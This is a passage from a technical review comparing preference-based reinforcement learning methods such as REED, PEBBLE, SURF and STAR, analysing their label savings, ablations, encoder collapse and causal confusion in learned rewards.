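On all three walking tasks, REED does better with 50 labels than PEBBLE does with 1,000. Calling this a twentyfold saving would be misleading, because PEBBLE barely learns from images. On walker-walk, going from 50 to 1,000 labels raises PEBBLE's score only from 0.06 to 0.11, while the score with REED's distillation loss rises from 0.18 to 0.68. Training on more images probably doesn't explain the difference by itself, because an auxiliary task that also used every stored image but didn't predict the next state left the score at 0.06 with 50 labels.

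The robot-arm comparisons are more informative, because PEBBLE improves with more labels on some of them. On drawer-open, REED's contrastive version scores 0.60 with 2,500 labels, while PEBBLE needs 20,000 to reach the same score. On button-press, the contrastive version scores 0.27 with 2,500 labels, while PEBBLE needs 10,000. On window-open, the distillation version with 5,000 labels matches PEBBLE with 20,000. Metcalf and colleagues summarize the saving on these tasks as fourfold, which seems fair. There are no labels to save on drawer-close, because PEBBLE already scores 0.93 with the smallest label budget.

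The distillation loss didn't collapse on images. On button-press it even beat the contrastive loss with 10,000 labels or more.

Images still work less well than joint readings. With 1,000 labels on quadruped-walk, REED scores about 0.7 from images and 1.1 from joint readings. On cheetah-run and sweep-into, no version learned a useful reward.

### Teachers that make mistakes

People give some wrong answers, so the saving in labels matters most if it persists despite those errors. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that REED helps especially when some labels are wrong. Their scores with the fewest labels (50 for walking tasks, 2,500 for robot-arm tasks) mostly don't support this. Each table cell gives PEBBLE's score, then the score of REED's contrastive version.

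| Task | Oracle | Mistake teacher | Noisy teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 0.21 → 0.62 | 0.22 → 0.44 | 0.18 → 0.54 |
| Cheetah-run | 0.35 → 0.70 | 0.26 → 0.51 | 0.24 → 0.66 |
| Quadruped-walk | 0.38 → 0.83 | 0.40 → 0.49 | 0.36 → 0.62 |
| Button-press | 0.37 → 0.49 | 0.21 → 0.42 | 0.34 → 0.45 |
| Sweep-into | 0.15 → 0.21 | 0.13 → 0.19 | 0.25 → 0.28 |

REED improves the score in all fifteen cases. But on the walking tasks, the gain is smaller with the mistake teacher, which flips 10% of its answers, than with the oracle. On quadruped-walk, the gain shrinks from 0.45 to 0.09. It does not shrink on button-press, where 2,500 labels from the mistake teacher with REED work about as well as 8,400 without it.

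REED performs much better with the noisy teacher, which errs mainly on close comparisons, than with the mistake teacher. On quadruped-walk, PEBBLE reaches 0.56 with 2,000 noisy labels. REED's distillation version matches that score with 50 and reaches 1.0 with 1,000. With the mistake teacher, the distillation version scores 0.47 with either 50 or 2,000 labels.

This difference makes sense because a wrong answer about two nearly equal segments provides little information about the reward, and an encoder that has learned from other data is less likely to fit it. The mistake teacher also flips answers on pairs where one segment is clearly better. The reward head is trained to fit those answers too, and predicting the next state doesn't help correct them.

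### A different base algorithm

Metcalf and colleagues also added REED to PrefPPO, which follows the original method of Christiano and colleagues but trains the policy with an algorithm called PPO. PPO learns only from fresh experience, so the agent improves more slowly than in PEBBLE. These are the scores with the oracle teacher:

| Task | Method | 50 labels | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
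| Walker-walk | PrefPPO | 0.51 | 0.93 | 1.0 |
| | With REED, distillation | 0.58 | 0.78 | 1.1 |
| | With REED, contrastive | 0.58 | 0.81 | 1.0 |
| Cheetah-run | PrefPPO | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| | With REED, distillation | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| | With REED, contrastive | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Quadruped-walk | PrefPPO | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| | With REED, distillation | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.2 |
| | With REED, contrastive | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

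PrefPPO's 0.51 on walker-walk and PEBBLE's 0.21 presumably have different denominators, so PrefPPO's much higher score may not mean it performed better. PrefPPO's scores are most likely relative to PPO trained on the true reward, which learns more slowly and is therefore easier to match.

On walker-walk with 200 labels, the auxiliary task lowered the score from 0.93 to 0.78, a drop of more than four times its standard error. PrefPPO on its own reaches 0.78 with only about 140 labels. On cheetah-run, REED made little difference. Neither version learned much on the robot-arm tasks, where no score with the oracle exceeded 0.23.

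Quadruped-walk is the exception again. With 50 labels, REED's distillation version matches PrefPPO with 1,000, and the contrastive version beats it. The contrastive scores are erratic, though. With the noisy teacher, they fall from 1.5 at 500 labels to 0.56 at 1,000, then rise to 1.6 at 2,000, so the sizes of the individual gains aren't very reliable.

Metcalf and colleagues blame a lack of variety in the data. An agent that learns slowly keeps visiting similar states, which gives the auxiliary task little new data. This would also explain the small gains on the robot-arm tasks, where successive states hardly differ. But it doesn't explain why REED helped PrefPPO on quadruped-walk and hurt it on walker-walk. Whatever the cause, a saving in labels measured with PEBBLE may not carry over to another algorithm.

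### Action distance

Verma and colleagues tested their action-distance and triplet losses with an oracle teacher on two tasks, allowing up to 1,000 labels on quadruped-walk and up to 10,000 on sweep-into.

On quadruped-walk, PEBBLE reached a return of about 400, while a policy trained on the true reward reached about 980. With both new losses, the policy matched the true-reward policy and was ahead of it for part of the training. On sweep-into, the policy trained with both losses succeeded in almost every attempt, while PEBBLE needed a very large number of labels before its success rate improved. Each loss alone also beat PEBBLE on both tasks, but using both worked better. So the action-distance loss seems to help even without the triplet loss and its doubtful assumption.

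Verma and colleagues say their method needs significantly fewer labels, but they don't give scores at smaller label budgets and list the effect of the budget as future work. Measuring the saving would require running their method with, say, 100, 250 and 500 labels to find where it matches PEBBLE with 1,000. They also don't state how many seeds they used.

Verma and colleagues' PEBBLE baseline also looks weak. Its return of 400 is 41% of the true-reward policy's, while Metcalf and colleagues report a normalised return of 0.86 for PEBBLE with the same number of labels on the same task. The first figure is the level a policy reached and the second is an average over training, but they are compatible only if PEBBLE was well ahead of the true-reward policy early on and then fell far behind. More likely, the two groups' versions of PEBBLE differ, perhaps in how they choose the questions. Verma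 and colleagues point out that their baseline agrees with the one published for SURF, the pseudo-label method. Still, against a PEBBLE as strong as Metcalf and colleagues', the gain from 1,000 labels would be much smaller, because there would be little left to improve.

The later paper, *Exploiting Action Distances for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, compares the two kinds of auxiliary task directly. According to its abstract, action distance beat auxiliary tasks that learn the environment's dynamics, as REED does, on six Meta-World tasks. It also beat a distance measure that ignores time, and it sped up policy learning. The abstract gives no scores or label counts. All six tasks are goal-oriented, where step counts should be most useful, and they come from the collection where REED's gains with numerical states were smallest. The result therefore doesn't show which auxiliary task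 would save more labels on a walking task.

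## Do the savings come from what the task predicts?

On the walking tasks, much of REED's gain seems to come from predicting the next state. On the robot-arm tasks with numerical states, changing the network's layout is enough to explain the gain.

REED changes PEBBLE's reward model in three ways at once. It trains the encoder to predict next states. It adds a loss that, whatever it predicts, could act as a *regulariser*, which keeps the network from fitting a few labels too closely. It also gives the state and the action separate encoders. If the gain comes from regularisation, a loss that takes less compute might work just as well. If it comes from the separate encoders, no auxiliary task is necessary.

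Two papers give some reason to take the regulariser explanation seriously. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) remarks that auxiliary tasks seem to help more than the information in their targets would explain. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that improves the embedding by predicting random features of the observations, even when the main task doesn't train the embedding. But these arbitrary targets still depend on the observations, so the network has to learn to tell observations apart to predict them.

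### An auxiliary task that ignores what happens next

Metcalf and colleagues tested the regulariser explanation with camera images. Their control task takes an image from the buffer, makes a second version of it by random cropping and slight colour changes, and trains the encoder to give both versions similar embeddings. It uses the same stored images as REED, REED's new network and the distillation loss, but neither the action nor the following image. These are the normalised returns with the oracle teacher:

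| Task | Method | 50 labels | 250 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | PEBBLE | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| | Augmentation | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| | REED, distillation | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| | REED, contrastive | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Quadruped-walk | PEBBLE | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| | Augmentation | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| | REED, distillation | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| | REED, contrastive | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
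| Cheetah-run | PEBBLE | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| | Augmentation | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| | REED, distillation | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| | REED, contrastive | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

The clearest case is walker-walk with 50 labels, where augmentation adds nothing to PEBBLE's score and REED's distillation loss triples it. The gap between the two is about ten times its standard error. With 1,000 labels, augmentation achieves about 60% of the distillation loss's gain over PEBBLE. So an extra loss on the same images can help a lot, but on this task it needs more than 50 labels to do so.

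The results on the other tasks are less clear. Averaged over all five label budgets, augmentation achieves about a third of the distillation loss's gain on walker-walk, 60% on quadruped-walk and more than 80% on cheetah-run, where all scores are low. On quadruped-walk with 50 labels, REED's lead over augmentation is less than two standard errors. On cheetah-run with 250 labels, augmentation scores twice as high as the distillation loss and ties with the contrastive loss, although Metcalf and colleagues write that REED always does better than augmentation.

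Besides having a different prediction target, the control trains only the state encoder, whereas REED also trains the action encoder and the three layers that combine state and action. The control also used half of REED's learning rate. Some of REED's advantage could therefore come from training more of the network or from using a higher learning rate. A closer control would keep all of REED's layers and settings and change only the target, for example by predicting the embedding of the current state or of a random state from the buffer.

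Metcalf and colleagues also conclude that the gain comes from encoding the dynamics and not from a particular loss, because the distillation and contrastive losses do about equally well on the walking tasks. This result rules out the details of the formula as the cause, but both losses predict the next state and both could act as regularisers, so regularisation could still explain the gain.

The augmentation task was run only on images, so REED's best-known results, which used 50 labels on numerical states, have no comparison with an auxiliary task that ignores dynamics.

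### The new network by itself

For numerical states, Metcalf and colleagues instead tested the network. They gave PEBBLE the new layout and trained it on preference labels alone. They conclude that the layout makes no meaningful difference, and that REED's gains therefore come from the auxiliary loss. With the oracle teacher, the scores are:

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | New network only | REED, contrastive |
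|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 250 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| | 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Quadruped-walk | 250 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| | 1,000 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.1 |
| Button-press | 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| | 5,000 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| | 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| | 20,000 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Sweep-into | 2,500 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| | 5,000 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
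| | 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| | 20,000 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The walking results support their conclusion. The new network does about as well as PEBBLE's or slightly worse, and REED does far better than both with 250 labels. However, the comparison doesn't go below 250 labels and leaves out cheetah-run. It would be surprising if the network explained the gain at 50 labels when it didn't help at 250, but nobody has published a 50-label test of it for numerical states. The augmentation control gives their conclusion some indirect support, since it used the new network and still scored no better than PEBBLE on walker-walk with 50 labels.

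The robot-arm scores contradict their conclusion. On button-press with 2,500 labels, the new network alone raises the score from 0.37 to 0.58, and adding REED's loss lowers it to 0.49. PEBBLE would need about 7,800 labels to score 0.58, by linear interpolation between its scores at 5,000 and 10,000 labels. The new network alone therefore reduces the labels needed about threefold, compared with twofold when REED's loss is added.

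The difference between 0.58 and 0.49 is smaller than its standard error, but nearly all the button-press comparisons favor the same version. Four label budgets and six simulated teachers give 24 comparisons. The new network does better without REED's loss in 22 of them, ties in one, and does worse only with the mistake teacher at 2,500 labels. The average difference is about 0.06. On sweep-into, the network does better without the loss in 12 comparisons, better with it in 10, and ties in two, so the auxiliary loss makes no consistent difference there.

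We therefore can't credit next-state prediction with any of the savings on these two tasks. This includes the 60% of labels that REED saves on sweep-into at a budget of 5,000, since the network alone scores 0.36 on that task and REED scores 0.34. The larger gains on robot-arm tasks that use camera images might still come from the prediction, but Metcalf and colleagues report neither control for those tasks.

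It is unclear why the layout helps. PEBBLE's network mixes the action with the whole state from its first layer. Giving the action its own encoder may keep the four numbers of a robot arm's action from getting lost among those of the state. The encoder also makes the network one layer deeper, which may help. Whatever the reason, anyone who compares auxiliary tasks on Meta-World should give the baseline the same network.

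### One loss at a time

Verma and colleagues kept PEBBLE's architecture, so a change of network can't be why the action-distance loss and the triplet loss each beat PEBBLE when used alone.

Each loss helps without the other, which is some evidence for both because they use unlabelled behaviour in very different ways. But the experiments don't show whether the step counts matter, because every version that beat PEBBLE had an extra loss. Shuffling the counts among the pairs of states would test this, since it would keep the loss's form, weight and range of targets but remove the information about which states are close. If a reward model trained on shuffled counts also beat PEBBLE, regularisation would be the more likely explanation.

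The closest published comparison is in the later paper, where action distance beat the distance measure that ignores time. Verma and colleagues tested the losses separately only on quadruped-walk and sweep-into, and they report the results as learning curves and a written description. They planned to test walker, cheetah, drawer-open and window-open later, so it's unknown whether the two losses help each other beyond the tasks they were developed on.

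### Collapse

Metcalf and colleagues report that when REED's distillation loss collapsed on Meta-World with numerical states, the encoder output a constant and ignored the action. They attribute the collapse to the similarity of the observations, which have an average pairwise cosine of 0.9. Successive observations are presumably even more alike, so a network that copies the current state already comes close to the lowest possible loss and gains little by learning what the action does.

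The auxiliary loss can't distinguish a perfect predictor from a collapsed encoder, which gives every input the same embedding, because both reach −1. Measuring how much the embeddings vary across a minibatch will detect the collapse. If the encoder stays frozen, the preference loss will also show it, because every segment gets the same total reward. Every predicted probability is then 0.5, and the loss stays at 0.69 no matter how many labels are added.

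The distillation loss may have avoided collapsing on camera images partly because of *batch normalisation*, as well as the images' lower similarity (an average cosine of 0.7). In the published code, the image version rescales each number in the state embedding to a fixed spread across the minibatch before projecting it, and the numerical version doesn't. The rescaling magnifies small differences, which probably makes training less likely to end in a constant embedding. Adding batch normalisation to the numerical version would be an easy test.

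The contrastive loss prevented the collapse, but on button-press the resulting reward models still did worse than the same network without an auxiliary loss. An embedding can therefore keep states distinct but be of little use to the reward head.

### Overfitting and competing losses

An encoder that overfits to near-duplicate transitions memorises them instead of learning how actions change the state. The auxiliary loss then keeps falling on the training transitions but not on new ones.

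Metcalf and colleagues used fewer epochs per update on the robot-arm tasks, but those tasks also have more frequent pauses. If auxiliary training runs at every pause, a transition from the exploration phase goes through the network about 500 times in a 500,000-step run on walker-walk (25 pauses of 20 epochs) and 1,000 times on button-press (100 pauses of 10 epochs). A million-step run on sweep-into would also make 1,000 passes (200 pauses of 5 epochs), but training only at every fifth update cuts this to 200. Metcalf and colleagues found that training less often helped on sweep-into, but they don't publish scores with and without the change. They apparently didn't use this schedule on button-press, where the auxiliary loss did the most harm.

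Even without memorising anything, the auxiliary loss can make preference predictions worse on held-out pairs while the auxiliary predictions improve, because it uses the shared layers for information that the reward head doesn't need. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a related trade-off in a network that estimates future reward. Predicting the next embedding had very mixed effects across environments, and the paper conjectures that it helps when the reward signal carries little information and may hurt when the signal is already sufficient. REED's results mostly fit this, since it helps most with the fewest labels and hurts performance on button-press at 20,000 labels.

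One remedy is to weight the losses. Verma and colleagues matched the scales of their losses, but the size of a loss doesn't show how strongly it affects the encoder. For example, adding 100 to a loss makes it larger but doesn't change any training step. REED trains on the two losses in turn, so it has no weight to set. The balance between them depends on the learning rates and the number of steps spent on each.

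Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, propose deciding at every training step whether to use the auxiliary loss. They compute the gradient of each loss with respect to the shared layers and take the cosine between the two gradients. If the cosine is negative, they update the shared layers using only the main gradient. Their example has a single parameter $\theta$, a main loss $(\theta - 10)^2$ and an auxiliary loss $\theta^2$. At $\theta = -20$, the gradients are −60 and −40, so raising $\theta$ reduces both losses and the auxiliary loss helps. At $\theta = 5$, the gradients are −10 and 10, so the rule switches the auxiliary loss off. Adding the two losses would instead stop training at $\theta = 5$, halfway between their minima.

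Du and colleagues prove that, with small enough steps, training under this rule converges to a local minimum of the main loss. They don't guarantee faster convergence than with the main loss alone, and they give examples where it is slower. In a test on handwritten digits, the auxiliary task was to classify the same digits rotated by 135 degrees. The error on upright digits was 2.11% without the auxiliary task, 2.50% with both losses added together and 2.37% with the rule, so the rule prevented only part of the harm. In small grid worlds, the auxiliary loss was to imitate a teacher trained for a slightly different task. After 10,000 steps, agents scored about 3 points with the rule and about 1 point with either the main loss alone or the simple sum. When the teacher was perfect, the simple sum did better than the rule, because noise in the gradients made the rule drop useful guidance from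 the teacher.

Their experiments cover image classification, grid worlds and Atari games, and the rule appears to be untested on preference reward models. Fifty labels would give a very noisy preference gradient. The rule also conflicts with the regulariser explanation. A regulariser resists a close fit to the training labels, so its gradient often points against the preference gradient, and the rule would switch it off just when the model starts to overfit. Computing the preference gradient on held-out labels would avoid this, but would leave fewer labels for training.

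### Spurious features

Held-out preference accuracy is itself an unreliable guide to how a reward model will perform. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models on 52,326 preferences for each of three simulated robot tasks, with no auxiliary task. The reward models predicted new preferences well, but policies trained on them mostly failed:

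| Task | Accuracy on new preferences | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the reaching task, the arm learned to fold up and spin. Higher speed came with slightly higher reward in the training data, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight, and spinning produced speeds far beyond any in that data. In the feeding task, nearly all the training examples approached the mouth from the front. The model learned to reward a smaller signed distance, which kept decreasing as the spoon moved past the mouth and behind the person's head. Tien and colleagues call this *causal confusion*, meaning that the model relies on a feature that correlates with the preferences but isn't the reason for them.

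All the labels were collected before the policy was trained. In PEBBLE's loop, the teacher would soon see clips of spinning and could reject them, so these failures are probably worse than those REED would have. With few labels, however, many features will fit the preferences equally well.

An auxiliary loss affects which of those features the reward head relies on. Suppose distance to the target and arm speed are perfectly correlated in the labelled segments, so their effects can't be told apart from the labels. If speed is more useful for predicting the next state, the auxiliary loss might make it three times as large as distance in the embedding. A linear head trained from zero gives each feature a weight proportional to its size, so speed also gets three times the weight. It therefore contributes nine times as much as distance, or 90% of the reward.

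REED's auxiliary loss would make the distractor problem worse in the reaching task, where the true reward depends on the distance to the target and the effort used, and the distractors are joint angles and speeds. Removing these distractors from the input greatly improved the policy. But a network needs them to predict the next state, so the auxiliary loss would push the encoder to keep them.

Step counts can cause a similar confusion. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a game in which the coin is always at the right end of the level during training, so agents can confuse running right with getting the coin. An embedding that reflects the number of steps between states would place the coin and the end of the level close together, and a reward head could hardly distinguish them.

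Next-state prediction should help against unpredictable distractors, such as a flickering light. Because the encoder predicts an embedding and not the raw state, it can lower its loss by dropping them. Dropping a distractor that stays constant within an episode, such as the colour of a wall, doesn't lower the loss in this way. The contrastive loss even favours such constant features, as with the goal position on Meta-World.

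Dropping a feature that the person cares about can do far more harm than keeping a distractor. In a version of the feeding task, Tien and colleagues removed information about the food on the spoon from the reward model's input. Success fell from 97% to 4%, because the robot spilled the food while bringing the spoon to the mouth. A policy trained on the true reward still succeeded 99% of the time without that information. If a frozen encoder has dropped a feature, the reward head can't use it, just as if it had been removed from the input.

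The itch-scratching task shows another limit. A scratch counts only if the contact point has moved far enough since the last contact and the force isn't too high. The reward model's inputs contained enough information to compute this, but it didn't learn the rule from preferences. Performance rose sharply once Tien and colleagues added an input that marked successful scratches. Next-state prediction probably wouldn't supply this feature, because the thresholds are part of the reward's definition and don't affect how the arm moves.

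The experiment with frozen reward models comes closest to testing REED on this question. New policies trained on REED's frozen rewards could have found new ways to exploit them, but they still did better than those trained on PEBBLE's. So REED doesn't seem to make exploitable errors worse overall on walking tasks. A direct test would add distractors to the state, some predictable and some random, and compare PEBBLE, the new network and REED on the same labels.

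Muslimani, Pechenizkiy and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Robustness in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparsity*, deal directly with irrelevant features. Their method, R2N, gives the networks sparse connections and rewires them during training so that they rely mainly on inputs relevant to the task. In tests with simulated robots and a simulated teacher, R2N significantly outperformed several other preference-based methods. It might be difficult to combine with REED, because next-state prediction may need the connections that are useless for the reward.

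## How do auxiliary tasks compare with other ways of needing fewer labels?

With 50 labels on simulated walking tasks, REED probably outperformed every method that Metcalf and colleagues compared it with. On robot-arm tasks, it performed about as well as SURF, the best of the other methods there. Methods from 2025 and 2026 reportedly produce good behaviour from as few as ten labels. Some of them rely on resources that REED doesn't use, such as a hand-written reward or a pretrained video model, and none of their main experiments includes an auxiliary prediction task.

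### What the earlier rivals add

*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) gets extra labels from the reward model itself, using the current model's predictions for unlabelled pairs from the replay buffer as pseudo-labels. It keeps a prediction only if the model gives it a probability above 99%, or 99.9% on some tasks. It also crops a random shorter stretch from each segment and keeps the label, assuming that a slight shift or trim wouldn't change a person's preference. Cropping makes the pseudo-labels more useful. If the summed rewards of two full segments differ by 4.6, the model gives its prediction a probability of 99%, and training on that prediction produces a loss of only 0.01. If the cropped versions differ by 2.3, the probability falls to 91% and the loss rises to 0.10, so the model has more to learn from the pair. However, training on pseudo-labels can also reinforce the model's confident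 mistakes.

RUNE, introduced in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Shu and colleagues, 2022), changes where the agent explores. It adds a bonus to the learned reward, equal to a weight times the standard deviation of the three reward networks' outputs. For outputs of 0.6, 0.3 and 0, the agent receives the mean, 0.3, plus the weight times 0.24. The weight shrinks during training. The bonus leads the agent to behaviour on which the networks disagree, which the teacher can then judge. On a door-unlocking task, RUNE succeeded in 80% of attempts with 2,500 labels, while PEBBLE succeeded in 66% with 5,000. With five runs and standard deviations of about 40 points, that difference could easily be chance. In their tests, Liang and colleagues also found that RUNE gained more than bonuses based on the errors or disagreements of next-state models.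 Those models predict the next state, as REED's auxiliary task does, but they only guide exploration and don't train the reward model's encoder.

Meta-Reward-Net (2022) lets the policy's performance influence the reward model. In *STAR*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe it as bi-level optimisation, in which one training problem is nested inside another. The inner problem involves the *Q-function*, the network that estimates how much reward will follow an action. Metcalf and colleagues caution that a policy that influences its own reward might bias what the reward model learns.

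Few-shot preference learning reuses labels from other tasks. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, pretrain a reward model on comparisons from ten Meta-World tasks to find starting weights that can be adapted to a new task with a few gradient steps on its labels. In the corridor, the model could learn the layout from the labels of ten people with different favourite cells, and would then need an eleventh person's labels only to locate that person's favourite. Whenever new labels arrive, the model returns to its pretrained weights and adapts again to all the labels so far. A version that continued training without this reset did worse.

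On six new tasks, Hejna and Sadigh used a twentieth of PEBBLE's largest label budget and reached a success rate near 100% on almost all of them. This comparison favors their method. They say PEBBLE needs 25,000 labels to learn to open a drawer, and a twentieth of that is 1,250. But in Liang and colleagues' runs, PEBBLE opened the drawer in 94% of attempts with 5,000 labels, so the saving on this task may be closer to fourfold than twentyfold.

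The regret model changes the formula that connects labels to rewards. The standard formula assumes that people compare the total reward within each segment. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, consider people who instead judge how far each segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. If actions have predictable results, this *regret* is

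$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big[\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big]$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the total reward that the best policy would still collect from state $s$. Suppose each step in the corridor costs 1 and the goal is cell 12. One robot walks from cell 6 to cell 8, another from cell 6 to cell 4. Both collect −2, so the standard formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. The first robot's regret is −6 − (−2 − 4) = 0, and the second's is −6 − (−2 − 8) = 4. The regret model therefore gives the first robot a 98% chance.

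Knox and colleagues report that their 2022 study found that the regret model fits human preferences better and needs fewer labels, with both human and simulated teachers. They also explain why the standard method works even if people judge by regret. In that case, the method learns the value of each action relative to the best one, and without estimation error, a policy that maximises this relative value is still optimal.

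Auxiliary tasks might help more if people judge by regret, because regret depends on where actions lead. In the corridor, $V^*$ is minus the minimum action distance to the goal, which is the number of steps needed to reach it. REED's simulated teachers don't judge by regret, so this is untested.

### Scores side by side

Metcalf and colleagues ran SURF, RUNE and Meta-Reward-Net on top of PEBBLE, with the oracle teacher and ten seeds per setting. These are their published normalised returns:

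| Task | Labels | REED, distillation | REED, contrastive | SURF | RUNE | Meta-Reward-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 50 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| | 500 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Quadruped-walk | 50 | 0.65 | 0.31* | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.83* |
| | 500 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.80 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Cheetah-run | 50 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| | 500 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
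| Button-press | 2,500 | collapsed | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| | 10,000 | collapsed | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Sweep-into | 2,500 | collapsed | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| | 10,000 | collapsed | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.28 |

In the published results, Meta-Reward-Net beats REED's better loss on quadruped-walk with 50 labels, 0.83 to 0.65, but the two starred numbers were probably swapped. If so, Meta-Reward-Net scored 0.31, which is below plain PEBBLE.

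With 50 labels, SURF is the most consistent alternative to REED. By the straight-line conversion used earlier, it scores as well as PEBBLE does with 150 to 170 labels on all three walking tasks, so it cuts the labels needed by a factor of about three. REED cuts them by a factor of 3 to 19 on the same tasks. RUNE with 50 labels only matches PEBBLE with about 60 on walker-walk, and it saves no labels on cheetah-run. With 500 labels, RUNE and Meta-Reward-Net tie with REED on quadruped-walk.

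On the robot-arm tasks, SURF is ahead of REED in three of the four rows, but by at most 0.04, well within the noise. The methods compared with REED all used PEBBLE's network on these tasks. With 2,500 labels, REED's network without any auxiliary loss did better than every method in the table, so SURF would need that network too for a fair comparison.

Metcalf and colleagues averaged each method's scores over tasks, label counts and four teachers, three of them imperfect. REED's contrastive version averaged 0.68, compared with 0.54 for SURF, 0.53 for PEBBLE, 0.50 for Meta-Reward-Net and 0.46 for RUNE. REED's distillation version averaged only 0.47, probably because its collapsed runs were counted as zero. Its reported average in the oracle comparison can be reproduced only by counting them that way.

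The competing methods rank differently depending on which group ran the experiments. Metcalf and colleagues tuned the settings specific to REED but kept the published settings for the other methods. SURF beats PEBBLE on average in their oracle runs, but does worse than PEBBLE on both walking and robot-arm tasks in Bai and colleagues' oracle runs. Meta-Reward-Net does much better than PEBBLE on robot-arm tasks in Bai and colleagues' runs, but about the same in Metcalf and colleagues' runs. There is even less evidence on how action distance compares, because Verma and colleagues used SURF's published figures and did not rerun SURF.

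### Newer methods

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, start from a rough reward and use the labels to correct it:

$$\hat r(s,a) = r_0(s,a) + r'(s,a,r_0)$$

The prior reward $r_0$ stays fixed, and a network learns the correction $r'$ from preferences. One of the priors tested is the negative of the distance between the robot's gripper and the object. Over five Meta-World tasks, the success rate averaged over training was 76% with this prior, compared with 64% for PEBBLE. On button-press, the final success rate with this prior stayed at 90% or more even when the number of labels was cut from the usual 10,000 to 1,000, while PEBBLE's fell below 60% with 2,000 labels.

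The labels can also correct a badly wrong prior. On the door-unlock task, Cao and colleagues reversed the sign of a reward that combined two distances, and the robot still reached a 100% success rate. But the method needs correct labels for this. When the teacher gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, the prior helped only slightly.

Bai and colleagues treat the shortage of labels as a problem of overfitting. The preference loss keeps falling as the gap between two summed rewards grows, so a model with few labels can become extremely confident about them. Their method, STAR, trains on softened labels. Instead of 1 and 0, the targets are $1-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, and the best gap between the two sums becomes finite:

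$$\sum_t \hat r(s_t^A,a_t^A) - \sum_t \hat r(s_t^B,a_t^B) = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the gap is 2.2, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 90%. STAR also trains a second, conservative Q-function only on actions in the replay buffer, and keeps the policy close to the one derived from that function. This reduces overestimation of future reward. On cheetah-run, the overestimate was 7% with STAR, compared with 25% for Meta-Reward-Net and 32% for SURF.

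| Version of STAR | Cheetah-run, return | Window-open, success | Sweep-into, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 492 | 10% | 42% |
| Softened labels only | 580 | 41% | 51% |
| Cautious Q-function only | 609 | 50% | 60% |
| Both | 714 | 65% | 81% |

Cheetah-run and window-open used 100 labels each, and sweep-into used 4,000. The row for softened labels is relevant to whether REED's gain comes from regularisation. Softening regularises the reward model without unlabelled data or next-state prediction, and it helps on all three tasks. It would be a simple control for REED, but nobody seems to have compared the two.

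*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces VOTP, a method that produces pseudo-labels without relying on the reward model. VOTP turns each segment into a video clip and embeds it with a network pretrained on videos of everyday human activities. It then matches unlabelled clips to labelled ones using *optimal transport*, which here finds the matching that minimises the total distance between the clips' embeddings.

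Suppose there are two unlabelled clips and one labelled pair, made up of a preferred clip and a rejected one. If the matching assigns the first unlabelled clip 80% to the preferred clip and 20% to the rejected one, it must assign the second 20% to the preferred clip and 80% to the rejected one. The score in favour of the first unlabelled clip is then 0.8² − 0.2² = 0.6, on a scale from −1 to 1. VOTP keeps the pseudo-label if the score is far enough from zero. With many labelled pairs, it adds up the evidence from all of them.

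VOTP works *offline*, so the policy learns from a fixed dataset and the agent collects nothing new. Luu and colleagues gave the main methods ten labels per task. The table shows average scores for four locomotion datasets, where 100 is expert level, and average success rates for four Meta-World tasks:

| Training signal | Locomotion | Meta-World |
|---|---|---|
| Ten labels only | 65 | 31% |
| Ten labels, with SURF | 60 | 51% |
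| Ten labels, with VOTP | 93 | 68% |
| Labels for all the pairs | 92 | 80% |
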